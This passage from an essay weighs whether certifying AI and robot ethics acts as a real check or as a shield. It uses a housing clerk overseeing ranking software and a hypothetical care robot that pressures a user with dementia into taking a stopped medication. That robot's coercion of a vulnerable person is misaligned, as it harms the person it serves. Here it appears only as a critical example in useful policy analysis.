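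Human oversight needs a test too. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by an American education charity, examines whose agency such statements protect. Its example is a housing clerk who oversees software that ranks applicants. The clerk may change any placement but has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each, and can't see what the ranking left out. An assessor who checked only that a human had the power to intervene would pass this arrangement. It would be much more informative to plant ten obvious errors in the list and count how many the clerk caught. The applicants would still have no way to object, which is a separate fault.

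A law signed in July 2026 made Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). For software that changes often, an annual audit works better than a single certificate. But these audits examine developers, so they are more like certifying a management system than certifying a product. A robot maker that buys its language model from an audited company may get better information about the model, but someone still has to examine the robot.

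### A shield or a check

Suppose the robot pressures a user with dementia into taking a tablet that a doctor had stopped. The family complains, and the maker replies, perhaps truthfully, that it followed every relevant standard and that an independent body has certified its management system. The manager who approved the two-reminder limit can cite the assessor, the assessor can cite the standard, and the committee that wrote the standard can say it left the limit to the maker.

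This is the main danger of certifying ethics, and it is greater than it is for a pressure trip because coercion may leave nothing for investigators to find. Once a team has its certificate, it may also stop asking whether the robot treats people well, particularly if a new hazard would mean paying for another assessment.

Supporters reply that without certification, users have only the company's word. A company that assesses itself can skip the hazard that would cost the most to fix, as it can with BS 8611, and nobody outside would know. An outside assessor can at least demand the logs, repeat the trials and refuse to sign. On responsibility, engineers reply that a certificate for a transmitter doesn't relieve the tank's owner of the duty to show that the whole trip system works, and that the law could treat a robot maker the same way.

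The reply is convincing where the assessor has something definite to check. An outsider who confirms that the camera has no power while its light is off gives users protection they couldn't get by themselves. The reply fails for a certificate that covers "ethics" in general, because the assessor has no clear grounds for refusing to sign, and the maker gains a broad claim that nobody has tested. An assessor whom the maker chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, and a vague requirement leaves more room for leniency than a precise one.

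A narrower certificate would be harder to use to avoid responsibility. It could state that version 4.2 of the robot never gave more than two reminders in 3,000 trials with adults who don't have dementia, that the maker chose the limit of two after consulting patients, and that the certificate expires with the next major update. The family of the user with dementia could see that nobody had tested the robot for someone like their relative. The issuing body would also need the power to withdraw the certificate, and users and carers would need a way to report to that body without going through the maker.
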